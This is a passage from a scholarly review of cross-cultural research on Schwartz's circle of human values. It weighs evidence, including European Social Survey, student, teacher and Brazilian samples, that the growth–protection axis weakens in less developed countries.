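Structural equivalence means that values relate to each other in the same way in every group. Values can be structurally equivalent even if Schwartz's circle is wrong. Suppose politeness, which Schwartz counts as conformity, appeared among the benevolence items in all 38 countries. Politeness would have the same place in every country, but the theory would be wrong about it. If this happened only in Japan, the theory could be right in general, with Japan as an exception. A judge who compares each map with the theory would record a misplaced item in both cases. Fontaine and colleagues separated the two questions by asking how well the theory describes the average of all the samples, and how far each sample departs from that average.

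Multidimensional scaling determines the distances between points on a map but not the map's orientation, so researchers can't compare two maps just by laying one over the other. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010), in *Are individual level and country level value structures different*, solved this problem in a related study with generalized Procrustes analysis, which rotates, flips and resizes maps until they match as closely as possible. Any remaining mismatch is a difference in shape. Such a comparison would reveal a flattened map, because rotating, flipping or resizing an ellipse can't make it a circle.

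Chance also affects where items fall on a map. Strack and Dobewall report that the 2008 study used 55 SVS items, which gives 1,485 correlations per sample. With so many correlations slightly off, some items will land in the wrong place even if the population fits the circle perfectly. Deviations from the circle are therefore evidence of real differences between countries only if they are larger than chance alone would produce.

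### What the study found

The first finding was that Schwartz's theory describes the average map extremely well. This is limited support for the theory, because the circle can fit the average map and still fail in some countries.

The second and third findings are that sampling fluctuation caused some of the deviations from the average map but could not account for all of them. Some countries organise their answers differently from others, as Schwartz and Sagiv also concluded.

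Students fitted the average structure better than teachers did, and samples from Western countries fitted it better than samples from elsewhere. Schwartz had noticed the same regional difference in 1994 but had found no difference between students and teachers, perhaps because his measure was too coarse. Neither comparison identifies a cause. Western countries are richer than most others, but psychologists also developed most of their questionnaires there, and these countries share a good deal of history.

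The fifth finding matters most for the circle, because it showed that the deviations followed a pattern. The contrast between growth and protection values was greater in more developed countries. Random error can't easily explain this, since it would be unlikely to weaken one particular contrast in poorer countries. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz later found the same pattern in European national samples.

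### How strong the link with development is

Strack and Dobewall report a standardised coefficient of −.879 between a country's development and its samples' deviation, after allowing for whether the sample was of students or teachers and for the possibility that development matters more in one group than the other. If one country is a standard deviation above another in development, its samples should deviate less by almost nine tenths of a standard deviation. The link was even stronger among teachers. The relationship is strong even for country-level data, where relationships are often stronger than between individuals because averaging over many people removes their quirks.

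The coefficient does not show how countries' maps differ from the average map. If the growth–protection axis gets longer as countries develop, the richest countries should deviate from the average too, in the opposite direction from the poorest, and countries in the middle should fit best. A coefficient near −.9 does not match that pattern if the deviation score measures distance from the average regardless of direction. The average map may happen to be closer to those of the rich countries, or answers from poorer countries may also be noisier, which would add deviations of every kind.

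When the researchers inspected the maps by eye, both diagonal axes, social–person and growth–protection, looked more pronounced in developed countries. They then checked the growth–protection contrast in the ratings themselves. After centring each person's answers, they averaged 11 growth items, such as "broad-minded", into one score and 15 protection items, such as preserving one's public image, into another, and correlated the two scores across the people in each sample. A strongly negative correlation means that people who give growth more priority tend to give protection less.

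These correlations ranged from −.7 to −.2. If both scores are normally distributed, a correlation of −.7 means that about 75% of people above average on growth are below average on protection. At −.2 the figure is about 56%, close to the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The correlation was more negative in more developed countries, with a standardised coefficient of −.765. This coefficient is better evidence about the growth–protection axis than the −.879, because it measures that contrast directly.

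### What centring adds to the correlations

Even the weakest of these correlations is negative, but this may not mean that growth and protection conflict at least a little in every sample. Centring by itself pushes correlations below zero, so Strack and Dobewall object that the measure can't show that the conflict is absent.

It is possible to estimate how large the effect is. Suppose 55 items have nothing in common except each person's general tendency to rate high or low, and all vary equally. After centring, the average of any *a* items and the average of any *b* other items will correlate at

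r = −√( *ab* / ((55 − *a*)(55 − *b*)) ).

With 11 and 15 items, this is −√(165/1760), or about −.31. So a sample would show a correlation of about −.3 even if growth and protection were unrelated or people answered at random. The weakest samples of 2008, at −.2, show no more conflict than such a sample would.

Real items are related to each other, so −.31 is only a rough baseline. Universalism and conformity, for example, are on opposite sides of the growth–protection contrast, but both concern other people, which can push the correlation upwards. A sample with a correlation of −.2 may therefore still have a small real conflict between growth and protection. Centring can't explain the link with development, because its effect should be about the same in every country, but it does mean that the weakest correlations are worse for the theory than they look.

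Fontaine and colleagues called the variation in this contrast their "most important finding", but their abstract describes it as a contrast that increases with development. Strack and Dobewall complain that such wording makes a strong result sound like support for the model. Their criticism is fair for samples near −.2, where hardly any contrast may be left. A sample at −.5 or −.6 still has a clear conflict between growth and protection, though a weaker one than in the most developed countries.

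### Why teachers don't show the effect of schooling

The circle fits students better than teachers, but this isn't evidence that schooling helps people to answer the SVS or to form a clearer set of values, because teachers have usually completed the kind of training that students are still going through. Teachers are also older, have a job, and in a fast-growing country may have grown up when it was much poorer. Students may have more practice with questionnaires, since university researchers find them easy to recruit. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

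Adults in poor countries have on average spent fewer years at school, so if the circle fits poorly in a survey of all adults there, the cause could be the country's poverty or the respondents' own lack of education. Fontaine and colleagues compared students with students and teachers with teachers, and the circle's fit was still linked to development. A lack of schooling among the respondents is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

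This control is better for students than for teachers. Some countries train their teachers for much less time than others do. If these are mostly poor countries, differences in training could partly explain why the link with development was stronger among teachers. Students in poor countries may also be an unusual group, with more money and more contact with the rest of the world than their teachers had at the same age. Comparing the study's two groups isn't enough to separate these possibilities.

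Neither students nor teachers represent ordinary adults. The link with development was stronger among teachers than among students, so it is reasonable to guess that it would be even stronger among farmers and factory workers, but this assumes that the general public differs from students in a predictable way.

In *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?*, Hanel and Vione (2016) tested whether students represent the general public in personality and attitudes. They used the World Values Survey to compare 6,352 students with 78,385 other people in 59 countries. The students were more educated by about two thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.68), a difference that a comparison of students with teachers leaves out. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 against 43, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of schooling.

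The direction of the gaps between students and the public varied between countries. Students rated themselves as less conscientious than the public did in Brazil, China and Germany, but more conscientious in Colombia and Pakistan. Hanel and Vione expected larger gaps in countries whose culture stresses individual autonomy, but found them for only one of their 12 measures, attitudes to dishonest and illegal behaviour. They found very similar results with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

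Hanel and Vione also found that students varied among themselves about as much as the public did. If students were unusually similar to each other, correlations in student samples would be smaller and so a poor guide to those in the whole population. Hanel and Vione did not measure the value circle, so their results can't show whether its shape differs between students and the public. They do show that researchers can't work out what the public is like by adding a standard correction to student data.

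### Fewer conflicts or less practice

Fontaine and colleagues offered two explanations for the weaker contrast in less developed countries. The first, a tentative one, builds on Schwartz's idea that values come from the problems every society has to solve. As Strack and Dobewall summarise it, people in less developed countries experience conflicts between individual growth and security less often and less intensely because of the kinds of work their economies offer.

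A man faces a choice between a secure job and badly paid work that interests him only if the economy offers many kinds of job and society expects him to choose one. In a farming village, a young man may take over his father's land because there is little else to do. He may value both independence and security without ever having to give up one for the other. If most people around him are in the same position, those who care more about independence have no particular reason to care less about security, so the two values will not be negatively correlated.

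One difficulty with this explanation is that the respondents were students and teachers, not farmers. A university student in a poor country has to choose a career, often between interesting work and a safe government post, and a teacher already has a salaried job that he or she could leave. If the explanation is right, the economy must influence people's values indirectly, perhaps through their parents or their society's expectations. That is plausible, but it involves a longer chain of causes, and the 2008 data do not measure how often anyone faced such a conflict.

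Poverty also may not weaken the conflict. People with no savings risk much more by leaving a secure job than people with savings do, so the choice between growth and security could be harder for them. A defender of the explanation could reply that a risk this large leads nearly everyone to choose security. The conflict would then be real but would barely show up in correlations across people, which depend on how people differ. This reply changes the explanation considerably, from people seldom facing the conflict to nearly all of them resolving it the same way.

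The second explanation is a lack of what the researchers called "test wiseness", meaning practice with questionnaires. People who have answered many surveys know to use the whole scale and distinguish between items. People with less practice may give most items similar ratings or pick numbers more or less at random. If less developed countries have more such people, the circle will look weaker there even if values are structured the same way. This explanation would predict a better fit among students than among teachers, provided that students get more practice.

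The correlations between growth and protection scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. Because of centring, the correlation should be about −.3 if growth and protection don't really conflict, and also if people answer at random. The social–person axis is more useful. Random answers should weaken it as much as the growth–protection axis, while a lack of conflict between growth and protection should not affect it. Both axes looked weaker in less developed countries on the 2008 maps, which slightly favours random answers as the explanation, but this was a judgment by eye. Later researchers have tested the role of questionnaire practice more directly.

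Both explanations could be true. A country that is moving from farming to office work usually also builds universities and carries out more surveys, so people get more choices and more practice with questionnaires at about the same time. A comparison of 38 countries at a single point in time can't easily separate the two explanations. Large national samples would help, with farmers, clerks and students from the same country answering the same questions.

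## National samples and pooled studies, 2011 and 2012

Samples of students and teachers can't show how well the circle fits a whole population. Researchers could test this in Europe with the European Social Survey (ESS), which has included a short version of the PVQ since its first round in 2002. Several teams analysed these data in 2011 and 2012 and disagreed about how serious the misfit is in less developed countries.

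### The European Social Survey and its 21 portraits

The European Social Survey (ESS) carries out about 1,500 face-to-face interviews in each participating country every two years. *The Human Values Scale* (ESS, 2023) reports that 38 countries took part in at least one of the first nine rounds, with more than 425,000 interviews in total. Each country draws a random sample of its residents aged 15 and over, so the respondents include pensioners, farmers and factory workers as well as students and teachers.

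The SVS was too long for the interview, so Schwartz proposed a short PVQ. The final version, the PVQ-21, has three portraits for universalism and two for each of the other nine values. According to GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the scale, national teams translated it into every language that at least 5% of a country's people speak as a first language. The pilot study had 444 respondents, all in two rich countries, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

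Two portraits measure a value only roughly. In the German data for 2012, GESIS estimates correlations of .98 between power and achievement and .92 between tradition and conformity, after allowing for measurement error. Even in a rich country, then, the PVQ-21 barely separates these neighbouring values. This is a problem for anyone who needs ten separate values, but it matters less for testing the two diagonal axes, because values that merge with their neighbours still lie at the same corner of the square.

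### The circle in 71 national samples

Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011) mapped 71 national samples from 32 countries, using the first three rounds of the ESS. They concluded that the circle holds across countries, and within countries over time. Bilsky and Janik's 2008 working paper covers the same three rounds and lists the results for each sample.

For the working paper, Bilsky and Janik started their multidimensional scaling with each item at its predicted position on the circle, then had the program move the points to match the correlations better. Such a program stops when small moves no longer improve the match, which can happen with more than one arrangement. Starting from the circle makes it more likely to stop near the circle. Bilsky and Janik argue that researchers with a hypothesis should prefer the solution that bears on it most directly. That is reasonable for testing whether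 the data are compatible with the circle, but it gives the circle an advantage over rival arrangements.

In Bilsky and Janik's tables, each of the ten values had its own region in 56 of the 71 samples, and 42 samples had no deviation. In 1994 Schwartz had found ten separate regions in only 29% of his samples. Some of this improvement probably comes from the shorter questionnaire, and Bilsky and Janik also allowed the lines between regions to bend.

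Bilsky and Janik also removed people who had given the same answer to more than 16 of the 21 items, and people with any missing answers. These rules excluded 8% of the German sample in the first round, 29% of the Ukrainian sample in the second and 30% of the Bulgarian sample in the third. Poverty can't be the only reason, since they also excluded more than half of the second Irish sample. But people who find the questions hard may be more likely to skip some or to repeat one answer. If so, the maps leave out some of the people who matter most for testing the circle outside educated groups.

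Deviations recurred in the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary and Portugal. In Portugal, security swapped places with tradition and conformity in all three rounds, which Bilsky and Janik would treat as fairly minor because all three are conservation values. In 15 samples, universalism lay behind benevolence, further from the centre, instead of having its own wedge. This deviation looks harmless in any one country, but the samples come from ten countries that are all in southern or eastern Europe: Bulgaria, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Poland, Romania, Turkey and Ukraine. A flattened circle could produce this pattern by placing universalism and benevolence in nearly the same direction from the centre.

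### How much is "somewhat"?

Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz also found that more developed countries had fewer deviations in their maps. Strack and Dobewall report that the number of deviations correlated at −.649 with an index of development, so development accounts for about 42% of the variation in how many deviations countries had (.649 squared).

They also repeated Fontaine and colleagues' test of the conflict between growth and protection, using five centred growth items and seven centred protection items. Within countries, the correlations between growth and protection ranged from −.7 to −.4. These correlations in turn correlated at −.852 with development, so the conflict was much stronger in more developed countries. Development accounts for about 73% of the variance between countries in the strength of the conflict.

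At first sight the weakest European samples, at −.4, still have a clear conflict, and a stronger one than the −.2 of the weakest student and teacher samples. But centring has a larger effect on a short questionnaire. The formula that gave a baseline of −.31 for the SVS gives the following for 5 growth items and 7 protection items out of 21:

r = −√( 5 × 7 / (16 × 14) ) ≈ −.40

By this rough baseline, the weakest national samples provide no more evidence of a conflict than the weakest samples of 2008 did.

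Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz concluded that the circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". Strack and Dobewall object to "somewhat", because correlations of −.649 and −.852 are strong. But a strong correlation doesn't necessarily mean a large misfit. If the length of the growth–protection axis increased linearly with development, but was only 5% shorter in the poorest country than in the richest, the correlation would be 1 and the difference would hardly matter. Settling the argument required measuring the length of the axis in each country without the distortion that centring causes.

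### Measuring the two axes

Strack and Dobewall did this with 98 samples from 33 countries, drawn from four rounds of the ESS from 2002 to 2008. They used a confirmatory factor analysis with three factors, or hidden sources of variation in people's answers: acquiescence, the social–person axis and the growth–protection axis.

They first combined the samples and located each of the 21 portraits on the two axes, centring the answers for this step. The resulting map followed Schwartz's circle. They then set every portrait at the same distance from the centre, so that only its direction counted. For example, the portrait of someone who wants everyone to be treated equally scores .79 towards the social side and .61 towards the growth side. The portrait of someone who wants to be rich scores .78 towards the person side and .62 towards the protection side.

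Next they went back to the uncentred answers and analysed each sample separately. They kept the portraits' positions fixed and gave every portrait the same weight on the acquiescence factor. The program then estimated how much people in that sample varied on each factor. A low estimate for the growth–protection factor means that people in that country hardly differ in how they weigh growth against protection, so the map is flat. Because acquiescence has its own factor, the answers don't need to be centred, and the method doesn't push the result towards a conflict.

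| Factor | Lowest variance | Highest variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiescence | 12% (Belgium, 2006) | 32% (Turkey, 2008) |
| Social–person axis | 10% (Turkey, 2008) | 29% (Slovakia, 2008) |
| Growth–protection axis | 2% (Turkey, 2008) | 22% (Austria, 2002) |

The growth–protection variance was eleven times as large in Austria as in Turkey, a bigger difference than "somewhat less" suggests. It also rose with development, which Strack and Dobewall measured with an index of five World Bank indicators: income per head, the share of workers in insecure self-employment or unpaid family work, women's share of seats in parliament, broadband subscriptions, and jobs in research. Within rounds, the variance correlated at .76 with this index. The social–person axis showed no such dependence.

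This last result makes random answering a less likely explanation, because random answers should weaken both axes, as they had seemed to in Fontaine and colleagues' maps. Slovakia in 2008 is the clearest case. It had the longest social–person axis of all 98 samples but a growth–protection variance below 5%, and careless answering can't easily produce that combination. Turkey is more ambiguous because both of its axes were short. Acquiescence also remains a possible explanation, since it was generally stronger where the growth–protection axis was weaker.

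### What Turkey's figures imply

The model gives a simple formula for the correlation between any two portraits:

r = *A* + *S* *s*₁*s*₂ + *G* *g*₁*g*₂

*A*, *S* and *G* are the variances of the acquiescence, social–person and growth–protection factors, and *s* and *g* are the positions of the two portraits. Positions are positive on the social and growth sides and negative on the person and protection sides. For Turkey in 2008, *A* = .32, *S* = .10 and *G* = .02.

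Take the universalism portrait about equal treatment and the stimulation portrait of someone who likes surprises and new things. The second scores −.79 on the social–person axis and +.61 on the growth–protection axis. Their correlation should be

.32 + .10 × (.79 × −.79) + .02 × (.61 × .61) = .32 − .062 + .007 = .265.

Equal treatment and being rich, a power portrait, should correlate at

.32 + .10 × (.79 × −.78) + .02 × (.61 × −.62) = .32 − .062 − .008 = .251.

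Schwartz's theory puts power opposite universalism and stimulation much closer to universalism. In Turkey, universalism's correlations with the two differ by only .014, which is less than a correlation typically varies by chance in a sample of 2,000 people. Someone in Turkey who cares more than most about equality is about as likely to care about wealth as about novelty.

The next table adds two more portraits. Its last column uses Turkey's figures for acquiescence and the social–person axis, but Austria's 22% for the growth–protection variance.

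| Correlation of equal treatment with | Turkey, 2008 | Turkey with Austria's growth–protection variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listening to people who are different (universalism) | .38 | .47 |
| Living in secure surroundings (security) | .37 | .29 |
| Surprises and new things (stimulation) | .27 | .34 |
| Being rich (power) | .25 | .18 |

In the Turkish column, equal treatment is associated about equally with tolerance and security, and less strongly, but again about equally, with novelty and wealth. The last column has the order one would expect from a circle. The association is strongest with tolerance, the other universalism portrait, and weakest with wealth. Security and novelty, which lie between universalism and wealth on opposite sides of the circle, fall in the middle.

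These correlations are implied by the model rather than observed in Turkey. They depend on reading each percentage as the variance of a factor, which is how Strack and Dobewall describe their estimates. If the percentages were instead shares of the variance in all 21 portraits, the gap between novelty and wealth would still be small, at about .04.

### The 1-in-21 threshold

Strack and Dobewall go further and suggest that some countries have no second dimension at all. They borrow a rule of thumb named after Henry Kaiser, which says that a factor is worth keeping only if it accounts for at least as much variance as a single item. With 21 items, that is 1/21, or 4.76%. They found less than 5% on the growth–protection axis in nine samples from five countries:

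| Country | Samples below 5% |
| --- | --- |
| Hungary | 2002 and 2008 |
| Romania | 2008 |
| Slovakia | 2008 |
| Turkey | both samples |
| Ukraine | all three samples |

The rule is sensible because researchers use an axis to summarise many answers, and an axis that accounts for less variance than one answer doesn't summarise much. But falling below the cutoff doesn't show that the axis is missing. A drop from 4.8% to 4.7% of the variance makes no meaningful difference, and a factor with 3% may still be real. The rule also comes from a kind of analysis in which factors absorb some of the random noise in the items. Strack and Dobewall's model separates out this noise, so their percentages aren't exactly comparable with the rule's cutoff. They call the exercise a "game of numbers", meant to sharpen the discussion.

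Only Turkey and Ukraine were below the line in every round, so at most these two of the five countries can be called consistently one-dimensional. Hungary was above it in two of its four rounds, Slovakia in two of its three, and Romania in one of its two.

Turkey's 2% shows that the second dimension, as Strack and Dobewall modelled it, is nearly absent there. This counts against the theory, but it doesn't show that Turks' values vary in only one way. The model fixed the portraits' positions using data from all 33 countries together. If people in Turkey differ along some other contrast, for instance because they connect caring for nature with health rather than with tolerance, the model would find little variance on the European dimension and miss the other contrast.

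The model as a whole fits the data moderately well. Its RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit on which 0 is perfect, averaged .078. Strack and Dobewall consider this satisfactory, though many researchers would want a lower figure.

I think there is strong evidence for an ellipse but only weak evidence for a line. Either shape is compatible with the maps of Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz, who did not judge their maps by flatness. In Bilsky and Janik's tables, Ukraine had all ten values in separate regions in both rounds they covered, and the only deviation was universalism lying behind benevolence. Ukraine therefore counts as a success for the theory in those tables, even though its growth–protection axis was among the shortest in Europe.

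### Schooling, communism and a country's average values

More developed countries in Europe don't always have more schooling. According to GESIS, 70% of respondents in Portugal and 60% in Spain had lower secondary education or less in the 2012 ESS samples, compared with 24% in Hungary, 13% in Ukraine and 11% in Slovakia. If a lack of schooling were the main reason for a weak growth–protection axis, Portugal and Spain should have been below the threshold, and Ukraine and Slovakia above it. Certificates are an imperfect measure of what people learned, but the gap is very large.

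A communist past is harder to rule out as an explanation. Four of the five countries below 5% were communist until about 1990, and Strack and Dobewall note that the European countries where growth values matter least mostly combine a communist past with a weak civil society. But Turkey, the fifth country, was never communist, and other formerly communist countries, such as Slovenia and Poland, were above 5%. A communist past therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient, but there are too few countries to tell how much of the correlation with development reflects a correlation with communism.

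Strack and Dobewall found that the variance on the growth–protection axis correlated most closely with the average respondent's position on that axis. In countries where people on average put protection first, they also differed less from each other on the axis. The correlation within rounds was .81, slightly higher than the .76 for development. Adding the development index to a sample's average position explained only another 0.6% of the variance.

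This connects a country's value priorities with its value structure, which Schwartz's theory keeps separate. It fits the suggestion that nearly everyone in an insecure country chooses security, which would leave little variation on the axis. But the average position and the variance come from the same answers, so how people use the scale could affect both. For example, Strack and Dobewall found that an imaginary respondent who gives the same answer to every portrait falls near the average positions of Israel, Latvia and Turkey.

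### Klages and the second dimension

Strack and Dobewall draw on Helmut Klages, a German sociologist who described a "value synthesis" in 1984, to explain how a second dimension could arise. In the terms of the circle, his idea is that people once differed mainly in whether they put others or themselves first. Those who cared about justice tended to accept obedience too, while those who wanted independence also tended to want success. As Western societies modernised, some people began to combine justice with independence. They no longer fitted on the old line between social and personal values, and their combination became the growth end of a second axis.

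If this is right, the flat map came first and the circle is a product of modern life. The value structure taken to be part of human nature would then be specific to modern societies. Strack and Dobewall add that further syntheses might one day turn the circle into a sphere.

Their data can't test this attractive idea. Klages's theory is about change within a society over decades, while the four ESS rounds cover six years, and nearly all the variation in development is between countries rather than over time. A good test would follow countries such as Romania or Turkey for a generation and check whether the growth–protection axis lengthens as they get richer. The theory also predicts that the change should come from people who rate both justice and independence highly, so Klages would be wrong if their share of the population stayed the same while the axis lengthened.

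### Pooling 318 tables of correlations

The ESS covers only Europe and a few neighbouring countries, always with the same questionnaire. Steinmetz and colleagues (2012) collected 318 correlation tables for the ten values from 88 studies, counting the ESS as one, with data from 251,239 people in 65 countries. The ESS supplied 95 of the tables. Sample sizes ranged from 27 to 4,937 people per table.

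Steinmetz and colleagues' collection is incomplete. They found 392 suitable studies, but only 42 of the articles printed the correlations. They wrote to 230 authors for the rest, but 157 did not reply, could not be reached or no longer had the data.

The researchers had criticised Schwartz and Boehnke for pooling all their samples, so they sorted the tables into eight clusters with similar correlations, without using information about country or questionnaire. They then tested the quasi-circumplex in each cluster, counting an RMSEA below .06 as acceptable, and separately checked whether the values came in the order the theory predicts.

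| Cluster | Tables | Main regions | Tables using the PVQ | Student or adolescent samples | RMSEA | Match to the theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 36 | Nordic countries (42%), the rest mixed | 58% | 61% | unknown | good |
| B | 43 | Eastern Europe (79%) | 100% | 0% | .080 | very bad |
| C | 36 | mixed, with most of the African tables | 53% | 47% | .092 | very bad |
| D | 47 | German-speaking countries, Latin Europe, Latin America | 85% | 70% | .046 | very good |
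| E | 35 | Eastern Europe, Latin Europe, German-speaking countries | 79% | 37% | .094 | good |
| F | 50 | German-speaking and Nordic countries | 100% | 4% | .057 | good |
| G | 54 | Latin Europe, English-speaking countries | 75% | 50% | .000 | good |
| H | 17 | English-speaking countries, Latin America | 40% | 65% | .038 | bad |

Only clusters D, F and G, which contain 151 of the 318 tables, passed both tests. Cluster H shows why both tests are needed. Its correlations fit the mathematical model well, but all ten values fell in one half of the circle, and even the most opposed values correlated at .62 after correction for error. In B and C the values split into two groups, with openness to change and self-enhancement in one and conservation and self-transcendence in the other. One would expect this split if the growth–protection axis were missing, and the result prompted Strack and Dobewall's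 study.

Comparing B with F is the most informative, because they are alike in nearly everything except region. Both consist mainly of ESS data, so nearly all the respondents are from the general population and all answered the PVQ. The circle fits in F, from German-speaking and Nordic countries, but fails in B, from Eastern Europe. The choice of questionnaire or a student sample can't explain this difference. This comparison doesn't independently confirm Strack and Dobewall, though, since both teams used the same survey and largely the same rounds.

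Steinmetz and colleagues warn against attributing the two-group pattern to Eastern Europe itself, because cluster E also contains Eastern European tables and its values fall in roughly the order the theory predicts. None of the tables in E came from the ESS, and more than a third covered students or adolescents. Perhaps the circle appears in Eastern Europe among the people psychologists usually recruit but is less clear in the general population. The evidence for this is weak, because only about nine of E's tables are Eastern European and E's statistical fit was no better than B's.

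Correlations between values were on average .08 lower in student and adolescent samples than in other samples, the largest average effect of any characteristic the researchers examined. They had expected older people to show the more differentiated structure. The lower correlations suggest that students are less inclined to rate everything alike, but not that their values fit the circle better. A high share of students didn't guarantee a good fit, since both D, the best match to the theory, and H, one of the worst, consisted mostly of student samples.

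Sorting the tables into clusters reduced the problem of averaging but didn't remove it, because the tables within every cluster except B and F still differed considerably. A good result for a cluster therefore doesn't mean that the circle fits every sample in it. Steinmetz and colleagues also had to assume that the questionnaires measure the same thing in every country.

Most of the world's poor people live in regions these studies barely covered. Of the 318 tables, eight came from sub-Saharan Africa and six from southern Asia, including one from India. Finland alone supplied 23. Seven of the eight African tables were in cluster C, where the circle fails, but they are weak evidence about Africa because they make up only a fifth of that cluster, which mixes all regions and both questionnaires.

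The ESS can't fill this gap. Strack and Dobewall describe its countries as relatively homogeneous, and even the less developed ones are not poor by world standards. Hungary and Slovakia belong to the European Union, and adults in Ukraine have more years of schooling than most people in the world. The growth–protection axis varies strikingly even within this narrow range. It might be weaker still in Ethiopia or Bangladesh, where many adults cannot read, but that extrapolation goes far beyond the data, which come from countries with nearly universal literacy.

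## Inside one country, inside individuals and across 104 countries, 2011 to 2018

European countries differ in income, schooling, language and history at once, so it is hard to tell which of these flattens the circle. Comparing regions of one country removes some of the differences. *Does Social Context Affect Value Structures?* (Fischer, Milfont and Gouveia, 2011) compared the states of Brazil and removed a further difference by studying only physicians, with answers from 13,414 of them across every state.

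### Brazil's physicians and its general public

Every physician has a medical degree, so a lack of schooling can't explain a difference in value structure between rich and poor states. The control is imperfect because some medical schools are better than others, and a physician in a poor state may have grown up in a rich one. Physicians also earn well by local standards, so the study tests the effect of living in poor surroundings more than the effect of being poor.

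Fischer and colleagues used a questionnaire from a rival theory by the Brazilian psychologist Valdiney Gouveia. Vilar (2020), in *A cross-cultural investigation of the Functional Theory of Human Values*, explains that Gouveia starts from two functions of values, guiding action and expressing needs, and combines them to derive the kinds of value. The theory contrasts personal with social values, a contrast close to the social–person axis. It also contrasts materialistic with humanitarian values, a contrast that Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, describe as roughly parallel to the growth–protection axis.

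The structure was fairly robust across Brazil, but the contrast between personal and social values was more stable than the one between materialistic and humanitarian values. This resembles the European pattern, but in Brazil neither differences in respondents' schooling nor Schwartz's own questions can explain it.

An axis is stable if the values keep their places on it from state to state. Short axes tend to be unstable because chance shifts are large compared with the distances on them, but an axis of any length can be unstable if people in different states understand some words differently. Fischer and colleagues also found that social living conditions explained how development affected the personal–social contrast, the more stable of the two axes, so poor surroundings in Brazil seem to disturb more than one axis. In Europe, Strack and Dobewall found no link between development and the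 social–person axis.

Sampling fluctuation also had a strong effect. The average state contributed only about 500 physicians, and poor states probably contributed fewer because they have fewer physicians. A poor state's map may therefore look irregular simply because its sample is small.

*Peculiaridades da Estrutura de Valores Básicos dos Brasileiros* (Teixeira, Sambiase and colleagues, 2014) analysed a representative survey of 3,774 Brazilians, interviewed face to face with the PVQ-21 for a United Nations project. The sample included 221 people who could not read or write and 941 who had not finished basic schooling, together about 31%, so it is a much harder test of Schwartz's circle than a sample of physicians or students.

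The circle fit the Brazilian data fairly well. The ten values occupied nine regions, because hedonism and stimulation shared one. Universalism lay behind benevolence, as it had in southern and eastern Europe. Teixeira and colleagues conclude that Brazil's structure "tends" towards that of developed societies, using that word because some opposing values did not correlate negatively.

In the researchers' coordinates for the 21 portraits, the standard deviation of the positions is about 0.56 along the social–person direction and 0.40 along the growth–protection direction, so the map is 72% as tall as it is wide. In the ideal layout they started from, the two are almost equal. Because they oriented the map with its longest direction horizontal, chance alone would make it somewhat wider than it is tall, but chance would not necessarily make the social–person axis the longer one.

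The measurements behind this map are poor. Cronbach's alpha ranged from .23 for power to .61 for achievement, and the two power portraits were far apart on the map. Even so, responses from a large middle-income country, where many respondents had little schooling, formed a recognisable, moderately flattened circle. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the circle appears only among educated people.

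### One person's values

All of these maps come from correlations across people. But Schwartz's argument for the circle is about conflicts within a person, such as the woman who has to choose between a job abroad and her parents. If her values follow the circle, her ratings should be highest at one point on it, fall gradually in both directions, and be lowest on the far side. Researchers can test this from her ratings alone.

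A little trigonometry shows how the two kinds of structure can come apart. Suppose a person's centred rating of a value at angle θ on the circle is

*a* cos(θ − φ) = (*a* cos φ) cos θ + (*a* sin φ) sin θ,

where φ is the direction of the person's most important values and *a* is how strongly he or she prefers them. Put the social end of the circle at 0 degrees and the growth end at 90. The first bracket is then the person's position on the social–person axis, and the second is the position on the growth–protection axis.

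If everyone in a country had a profile that was a perfect wave round the circle, with half the people peaking exactly at the social end and half exactly at the person end, sin φ would be zero for all of them. They wouldn't differ on growth against protection, so a map of the correlations would be a straight line. The same would happen if everyone leaned towards protection to the same degree. A national map can therefore be flat even when every person's values follow the circle.

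Gollan and Witte tested individual profiles in *From the Interindividual to the Intraindividual Level* (2014). According to Rudnev and colleagues, they found that the circular model fitted quite well for more than 70% of European respondents, but less well in southern and eastern Europe. Flattening alone would not produce this regional difference, since everyone's profile in the imaginary country above fits perfectly. Some people in poorer parts of Europe must either answer less consistently or organise their own values differently.

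The 70% figure should be treated with some caution. A wave fitted to ten random numbers accounts for about 22% of their variation on average, so some people will appear to follow the circle by chance. People across cultures also largely agree on which values matter most. If nearly everyone rates benevolence high and power low, nearly everyone's profile will contain part of a wave, because the two values are almost opposite each other on the circle. A strict test would have to show that the differences between people's profiles follow the circle.

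Ingwer Borg, Anat Bardi and Schwartz used another method, an unfolding model, in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* (2017). The model places people and values on the same map, with each person close to the values they rate highly and far from the others. If the values form a circle, someone near benevolence has to be far from achievement. The researchers applied the model to five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, which between them had answered three of Schwartz's questionnaires, and concluded that "almost each individual's value priorities" follow the circle.

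This is good evidence for the theory as an account of how people weigh their values. It offers little evidence about poverty, because the British and American samples come from rich countries and the Iranian respondents were university students. Both studies also cover only people's general preferences. *Between- and within-person structures of value traits and value states* criticises research on the circle for this limitation and treats value states as a separate subject with their own structures.

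### Five classes of Europeans

Vladimir Magun, Maksim Rudnev and Peter Schmidt combined the two approaches in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (2016) by sorting people by their whole profile. They used latent class analysis, which looks for groups whose members have similar chances of giving each answer to each question. Their data came from 28 countries in the 2008 round of the European Social Survey, and the model included a separate factor for acquiescence.

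They found five classes. Four lie along the social–person axis: a strong and a weak social class, and a strong and a weak person class. About 80% of Europeans belong to these four. The remaining 20% form a growth class, whose members give high importance to both openness to change and self-transcendence. The growth class's share of a country's population was closely related to economic development, more closely than any single value was. In some of the less developed countries, nobody belonged to it.

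Klages's idea of a value synthesis predicts such a class, and a short calculation shows how a second dimension could arise from it. If a share *p* of a country's people belongs to the growth class and lies a distance *d* from everyone else on the growth–protection axis, the resulting variance on that axis is

*p*(1 − *p*)*d*².

With no growth class, the variance is zero. At 5% of the population it is .05*d*², and at 20% it is .16*d*², more than three times as much. A modest minority is therefore enough to turn a line into an ellipse. According to the formula, the axis should begin to shrink again once more than half of a country belongs to the growth class.

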